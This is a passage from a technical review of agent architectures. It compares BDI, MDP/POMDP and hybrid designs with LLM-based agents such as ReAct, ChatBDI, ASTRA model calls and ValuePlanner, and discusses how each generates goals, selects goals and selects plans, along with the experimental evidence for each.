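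To get an i-plan from a policy, the agent follows the policy from its current state, assuming every action has its most likely outcome, until it reaches a state with a higher value than its neighbours. That state becomes the intention, and the actions along the way become the i-plan.

An i-plan obeys a policy if it prescribes the same action as the policy in every state it expects to pass through. Simari and Parsons prove that in a fully observable world without chance, an agent that always picks the intention with the highest reward, and then the i-plan with the highest reward, obeys an optimal policy. (The two agents must also break ties in the same way.)

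When actions have uncertain outcomes, the proof requires the agent to pick the intention with the highest expected utility before it looks for a plan. Simari and Parsons identify this requirement as the reason BDI agents struggle to act optimally, since the agent would need to know the best goal before considering what resources it would require or how likely it is to succeed. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent has already solved the problem of choosing a goal before a plan.

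The opposite conversion starts from an i-plan with utility U and gives the i-th action the value

value of action i = i × U

The values rise along the path, so they lead the agent towards its goal. Suppose the household robot plans to drive to the kitchen, take the medicine and drive to the bedroom. If U is 1, these actions get the values 1, 2 and 3. All other actions start at 0, and value iteration then spreads the values to the remaining states. The i-plan doesn't cover what to do if somebody pushes the robot into the dining room, but the policy does. After a few rounds of value iteration, the robot returns to its path by the shortest route. After more rounds, it may find a better way to the bedroom that doesn't rejoin the path.

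This conversion relates intentions to policies but leaves out desires, so the policy has no record of the goals the agent considered and rejected. It also captures the agent's intentions at only one moment, so if the owner leaves for hospital and the robot drops its errand, the old policy will still send it to the bedroom.

Simari and Parsons show that one policy can cover changes of intention if the agent works out in advance what it would intend in every state. This could take as much computation as solving the MDP, or more. Intentions would also depend entirely on the current state, so the agent would no longer be committed to them. Two robots in the same hall with the same beliefs may be on different errands, but a policy prescribes the same action for both. A designer could solve this by including the current intention in the state, but ten possible intentions would make ten times as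 many states.

### A hybrid with desire levels

*A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (Rens and Moodley, 2018) combines separate goals with planning under uncertainty. The agent uses a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which it doesn't know the current state for certain and holds a probability for each possible state.

The designer supplies the goals. Each goal g has a weight W(g), and the weights add up to 1. A satisfaction function σ(g, B) measures from 0 to 1 how well the agent's beliefs B indicate that the goal is met. If a goal is not currently an intention, its desire level D(g) grows on every cycle:

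D(g) ← D(g) + W(g) × (1 − σ(g, B))

For example, if tidying has a weight of 0.2 and the room is half tidy, the robot's desire to tidy rises by 0.1 per cycle. Desire levels never fall, but the level of an intention stays constant while the others rise, so the agent eventually pursues any goal it has neglected.

After each action, the agent revises its intentions:

1. It finds the goal with the highest desire level and adds it to its intentions if the designer has listed it as compatible with all of them.
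2. It removes an intention whose satisfaction has risen too slowly over the last few steps, as long as another intention remains.
3. If its only intention is making too little progress and is incompatible with the most desired goal, it replaces the intention with that goal.

The second step gives an intention time to succeed without letting the agent pursue it forever. In an example from Rens and Moodley, an agent that wants a snack after a film finds that somebody has stolen its wallet. It stops trying to buy the snack and heads home, where the desire for a snack is likely to become an intention again.

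The planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and chooses actions for all the current intentions together. It scores each step by adding up the weighted satisfaction of the intentions and subtracting a penalty for the action. It could therefore find the shared trip to the gate, provided that the flowers and the post are both intentions and the trip is short enough for its benefits to fall within those steps. A norm could add an extra penalty to some actions, and a value could affect the goal weights.

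Planning like this takes time, so Rens and Moodley add a plan library. The agent first looks for a plan that the designer wrote for similar intentions, then for one it generated earlier when it had similar intentions and beliefs. If it finds neither, it generates a new plan and stores it. Their experiments did not use this library.

In the first experiment, the agent moved around a 6 × 6 grid with the goals of visiting each corner and collecting 12 scattered items. Most actions had a 5 per cent chance of going wrong. The agent looked three steps ahead and took 100 actions in each of ten trials. When collecting had all the weight, it collected an average of 11 items. When collecting and one corner each had half the weight, it collected an average of 3.5 items and reached that corner 4.6 times. With equal weights for all five goals, it reached each corner an average of 2.2 to 2.5 times but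 collected only 0.6 items. The weights influenced the agent's behaviour, but equal weights didn't produce equally good results for every goal.

The second experiment tested whether it helps to pursue two goals at once. The agent had to keep the total voltage of a battery pack within a range while also charging the batteries, which it could do only by taking them out of the pack. The table shows how often the voltage was in range over 50 actions:

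| Weight on voltage / charging | Both goals at once | One goal at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 65.8% | 53.6% |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 56.6% | 48.8% |

Pursuing both goals at once helped in two of the three cases. With only ten trials for each, the small difference in the first case may be chance. Rens and Moodley did not run an ordinary BDI or POMDP agent on the same tasks, so the experiments show that their design is workable but not that it is better than either design it combines.

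The architectures answer the four questions as follows:

| Architecture | Where goals come from | How it chooses goals | How it chooses means | Where a norm or value could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsumption | No explicit goals | Designer's wiring | Designer's wiring | An extra layer |
| Three-layer designs | Usually a user | Planner, if at all | Planner, then sequencer | Planner, or fixed limits in the bottom layer |
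| Soar | Proposal rules | Preferences between operators | The same, often in a substate | Evaluation rules |
| ACT-R | Rules that change the goal buffer | Competition between rules, by match and utility | The same competition | Rules, or rewards that shape utility |
| HTN planning | Tasks supplied from outside | No selection | Search through stored methods | Conditions on the steps of a plan |
| Goal-driven autonomy | Explanations of surprises | A separate goal management step | A planner | Forming and ranking goals |
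| MDP | No separate goals; one reward function | No separate step | Policy with the highest expected reward | Rewards, penalties or forbidden actions |
| Rens and Moodley's hybrid | Designer's list | Desire levels, compatibility and recent progress | Stored plans, or a short search for all intentions together | Goal weights and action costs |

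## How are the three choices made in agents built on language models?

A language model turns a text prompt into more text, so it needs other software to act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. The harness writes the prompt and reads the reply. If the reply calls for a tool, such as a web search or a motor command, the harness runs it, adds the result to the next prompt and calls the model again. In ReAct, a well-known version of this loop, the model alternates between reasoning and action.

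Suppose the household robot works this way. Its prompt lists the tools it can use and reports that the battery is at 18 per cent, that the owner has called for her medicine and that there are newspapers on the living room floor. The model might reply as follows:

| Text in the reply | Choice |
|---|---|
| "The owner wants her medicine, the battery is low and the living room is untidy." | Goal generation |
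| "The medicine comes first, and there is enough charge for it." | Goal selection |
| "The hall is the quickest way to the kitchen." | Plan selection |
| drive(hall) | Next action |

A single model call made all three choices. The model could also have returned only drive(hall), which would not show whether the newspapers had affected the decision.

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the robot stays on its errand only if the harness includes the earlier text in the next prompt and the next reply continues from it. A BDI program stores its intentions separately and has rules for removing them, but the plain loop has no such rules, so the goal can change on every call. A designer can change this by splitting the work, as in Plan-and-Solve, where the model writes a whole plan before the agent carries out any of it.

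### Which choices have gone to learned components?

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reviews 98 works and sorts them by the part of a BDI agent that machine learning handles. It includes many agents whose designers never mention BDI but whose parts correspond to those of a BDI agent. About half of the works use language models.

Planning is the most common use of learned components, with 62 works, and in 51 of these the component writes new plans. Older systems more often learned to select from a plan library. Some used decision trees to estimate how likely each stored plan was to succeed, and updated the trees as the agent gained experience. Learned components represent the agent's beliefs in 46 works, 27 of which also appear under planning. Only three works use learned components to select goals (Wooldridge's filter function),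 and none use them to generate goals (his options function).

Agiollo and Omicini suggest that designers hesitate because these steps need reliable results, and it is hard to verify what a neural network will produce. Language models do sometimes generate goals, despite the count of zero. The model generated three in the robot's reply above, but the review treats this kind of goal generation as implicit. The three works on filtering also mostly select goals as a by-product of something else. In one, a language model breaks a goal into subgoals, which the review counts as filtering.

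### ChatBDI

One way to combine language models with BDI agents is to take goals from a person and leave goal selection and plan selection to the BDI program. ChatBDI, which Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando presented in 2025, uses a language model as an interface between people and BDI agents. According to Agiollo and Omicini, the model in such systems turns a person's words into goals and helps explain the agent's actions, while the agent finds its plans by purely symbolic processing.

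With an interface like this, the household robot's owner could say, "Could you get my pills?", and the model would translate the request into deliver(medicine), which triggers two of the robot's plan-rules. The programmer wouldn't have to anticipate her wording. However, a mistake in the translation would give the program the wrong goal. For example, the model might leave out "after lunch" when the owner asks for her medicine after lunch.

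### Model calls inside an agent program

The model can also supply part of a plan. *astra-langchain4j* (Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea, 2026) describes a library that lets a step in an ASTRA program call a language model. The programmer writes a prompt template with gaps that the library can fill from the agent's current beliefs. For example, a belief that block a is on block b becomes a sentence in the prompt. Another template extracts the answer from the reply so later steps in the plan can use it.

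Collier and colleagues built a tic-tac-toe player in which an ASTRA program kept track of the board and the turns, and called a language model only to choose a square. Its opponent was a program that always took the first empty square. The opponent consistently beat the player that used GPT-4o mini, which sometimes chose occupied squares. Gemini 1.5 Flash did no better.

They then tried two more elaborate designs:

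- A second model call judged each proposed move, and the program requested another if the verdict was bad. The verdicts were inconsistent. The model sometimes rejected a move that would have blocked a win, and sometimes rejected every move available.
- The program first asked the model whether the player could lose from the current position, and used the answer to choose between two prompts. At one point this player was beating the simple program consistently, but when Collier and colleagues ran the same code on a later day, it began losing again.

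In a block-stacking problem, the model did badly when the program requested one action at a time. It did better when the program requested a complete sequence, and could then build the tower a, b, c. But for the tower b, a, d, it returned a plan much like the one for a, b, c.

These trials were informal, with no count of games won and lost. Collier and colleagues accept that their prompts may have been at fault, and the tic-tac-toe players used small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about newer models. The published rule for choosing a square copies the row and column directly from the model's reply. A programmer could add a condition that the square must be empty, which would have caught the illegal moves but not the bad moves that were legal.

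### Rules for adopting proposals

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) makes such checks the main principle of a design. The model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but explicit rules control what the agent does with them. Adoption filters determine when a candidate goal becomes an intention, for instance after a feasibility check or a person's approval. Execution monitors check that the conditions for the plan still hold. Reconsideration policies specify how often the agent replans and which signals trigger replanning.

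Nowaczyk's main example is an agent that looks after the power systems of a fleet of autonomous vehicles:

1. A vehicle reports that it is overheating, and a goal manager creates the goal of diagnosing the fault.
2. The model proposes that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells. It drafts a plan to fetch detailed temperature maps, simulate the battery and reduce the vehicle's power if the risk is too high.
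3. A verifier compares the explanation with known types of failure and checks the plan against the fleet's policies.
4. Another component checks the details of each command and runs the simulation before anything reaches the vehicle.
5. If the simulated risk is above the limit, a supervisor program authorises a reversible cut in power. If any check fails, the agent leaves the vehicle alone and alerts a person.

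The goal comes from an alert, the model generates the plan, and the rules determine whether the agent adopts it. Nowaczyk supports the design with arguments and this example but does not measure its reliability.

The checks should work well against commands that exceed a limit or use a forbidden tool. They offer less protection against an explanation that fits a known type of failure but is wrong in this case. Like the ethical governor in Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's design, a filter also can't supply the best option if it was never proposed.

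### An agent that generates goals from values

In all three of these designs, the agent's goals come from a person, a programmer or an alert. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePlanner, an agent meant to find something worthwhile to do when nobody has given it a task. It operates in a simulated home with 94 objects.

Like the meal robot, ValuePlanner uses values adapted from Schwartz's theory, but the values produce its goals instead of only affecting its choice of plan. The seven values are physical security, security of the surroundings, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after the home) and enrichment (making everyday activities more meaningful). Each agent's persona gives every value a weight. The agent tries to maximise the weighted total of its gains in these values, as in Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' simulations.

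The agent works as follows:

1. A language model, the generator, proposes a list of subgoals. Each must describe a lasting result, such as a cup being full of water, and not a step towards it, such as turning on the tap.
2. A second call to the same model, the critic, assesses how much value the list would gain and whether it could be more efficient. The generator revises the list, for up to four rounds.
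3. Fast Downward, a classical planner, searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the first subgoal.
4. If it finds none, the model looks for the error and changes the subgoal. If the agent achieves the subgoal, the model reviews the rest of the list.

The language model generates and selects the goals together, and a separate program, the planner, searches for plans to achieve them. Zhang and colleagues gave the planner only 15 seconds, so a failed search may mean that it ran out of time. They describe a failed search as proof that the subgoal is unreachable, which is too strong.

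The weighted total also has no term for effort, and the model lists the subgoals before the planner works out how to achieve them. The household robot could therefore still choose the flowers over tidying, even though the extra effort outweighs the extra benefit. The review in step 4 helps the agent combine trips. For example, an agent already at the fridge can take out the milk it needs for a later subgoal.

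Zhang and colleagues tested each of five personas twice, once starting rested and fed and once starting tired and hungry. They compared ValuePlanner with four other agents built on language models, and gave every agent the same descriptions of the values. Another language model scored the value gained and inferred each agent's priorities from its actions. The "match" column shows how well those priorities agreed with the persona, where 1 is perfect agreement.

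| Agent | How it decides | Value gained | Match | Types of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One step at a time | 7.60 ± 3.03 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion | Revises its plan using written feedback | 11.48 ± 5.09 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | Makes a whole plan in advance | 11.80 ± 5.69 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | Samples plans to satisfy desires | 11.91 ± 4.88 | 0.75 | 10.10 |
| ValuePlanner | Chooses subgoals by value, then plans | 17.08 ± 7.15 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

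ValuePlanner gained 43 per cent more value than the next best agent and used a wider range of actions, so it was not just repeating one high-value action. It matched its persona no better than the other agents.

The scores depend on a language model's judgement, but a study with 13 people gives them some support. The participants compared pairs of behaviour records, and their preferences correlated strongly with the model's scores.

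It is less clear that separating goals from plans produced the gain. Without the critic, ValuePlanner scored 12.42, barely more than D2A. Two rounds of criticism raised the score to 14.61, and four rounds raised it to 17.08. Most of the advantage therefore came from repeatedly improving the list of goals, which also takes more model calls. Giving every agent the same number of calls would be a better test of the separation.

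Reviewing the list after each subgoal did not increase the value gained either. An agent that never adjusted its list scored 18.30, slightly more than the full version, although the difference is small compared with the variation in scores. Adjustment reduced failed actions from 5.13 to 2.97 per cent. Zhang and colleagues argue that it also makes behaviour more coherent, but this comparison did not measure coherence.

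The designs divide the three choices like this:

| Design | Goal generation | Goal selection | Plan selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | User or model | Model | Model, often in the same reply |
| ChatBDI | User, with the model translating | BDI program | BDI program |
| ASTRA with model calls | ASTRA program | ASTRA program | ASTRA program, with the model filling in some steps |
| Nowaczyk's proposal | Users, alerts and policies | Adoption rules | Model drafts, rules accept or reject |
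| ValuePlanner | Model | The same model, with a critic | Classical planner |

### Are agent builders reinventing BDI?

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that much of what companies sell as "agentic AI" is what researchers have long called intelligent agents. One of his examples is an ordinary multi-agent system, a smart home in which a central system coordinates agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances. He also compares ReAct with earlier planning agents that combined internal reasoning with external actions. He worries that developers who don't know the older research will repeat its mistakes, for example by building agents that can't communicate with each other because they lack shared standards.

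Collier and colleagues provide some practical support for this view. They took a travel planner from AutoGen, a framework for agents built on language models, and rebuilt it in ASTRA. One agent drafts a three-day trip to Nepal, another suggests local activities, a third gives advice about language, and a fourth combines their results. A long-established message protocol was enough to coordinate them. Collier and colleagues add that a single agent could handle most such workflows.

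The usual reply is that hand-written goals and plans don't scale. If the household robot's owner asks it to make the spare room nice for her sister, no plan-rule will match unless a programmer anticipated the request. A language model can break the request down into airing the room, changing the sheets and putting flowers on the table. Botti accepts this point and calls the ability to interpret an arbitrary instruction a leap in capability over a BDI agent with only a fixed library of plans.

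ValuePlanner supports this reply only in part. Nobody wrote its subgoals in advance, but people did have to define every action and the properties of every object. That is less to write by hand than a full plan library, but the agent still can't use actions or properties that nobody defined. For example, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't discover that a bowl would also work as a lid.

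The two sides mostly address different questions. A language model can replace much of the knowledge in a plan library, but that doesn't settle when an agent should drop a goal or what it should do when two goals conflict, which are the questions BDI researchers have studied. But Botti's argument is conceptual and historical, so it doesn't establish that adding explicit intentions would make today's agents perform better.

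### Does a stated intention govern the next action?

The comparison with BDI also depends on whether a sentence that looks like an intention works like one. An AgentSpeak interpreter takes the next step directly from the intention it is executing. In the plain loop, the harness runs only the tool call. If the model wrote that the medicine came first but ended its reply with drive(living_room), the robot would go to the living room. The sentence about the medicine can affect the robot's actions only by influencing the text the model produces after it.

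ValuePlanner connects subgoals to actions more strongly. It passes the model's subgoal straight to the planner, so every action belongs to a plan for that subgoal. In Collier and colleagues' second tic-tac-toe design, the program also used the model's answer to choose the next prompt, but the model could still pick a move that did not address the danger it had just reported.

In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 experiments, agents in the same starting state behaved differently with different personas. One that valued pleasure chose leisure, and one that valued stewardship cleaned. People who saw only an agent's actions could infer the order of its values better than chance. Even ReAct, which has no separate planner, matched its persona about as well as ValuePlanner did. Values stated in a prompt can therefore shape behaviour over a whole series of actions. But the experimenters wrote those values,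 so this is only indirect evidence that an intention the model writes for itself controls what it does next.

The tic-tac-toe trials are a reason for caution. The model proposed a good blocking move and then judged it to be bad, so its two replies could not both have expressed one settled view of the position.

Better records would make such contradictions easier to find. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) defines a standard vocabulary for recording which beliefs led to a desire, which desire an intention fulfils and which plan the intention specifies. The researchers have combined this vocabulary with language models. These records can still be wrong, because a model could choose an action first and produce a suitable intention afterwards.

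A more direct test would change the stated intention and keep the rest of the prompt the same. For example, a tester could replace "the medicine comes first" with "tidying comes first" in the robot's transcript. If the robot still drove to the kitchen, the sentence was not determining its actions. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Collier and colleagues report a test like this.

A designer who doesn't want to rely on the sentence can have the program store the chosen goal and reject any tool call that doesn't serve it. But somebody then has to write down which actions serve which goals, or trust another model to judge this.
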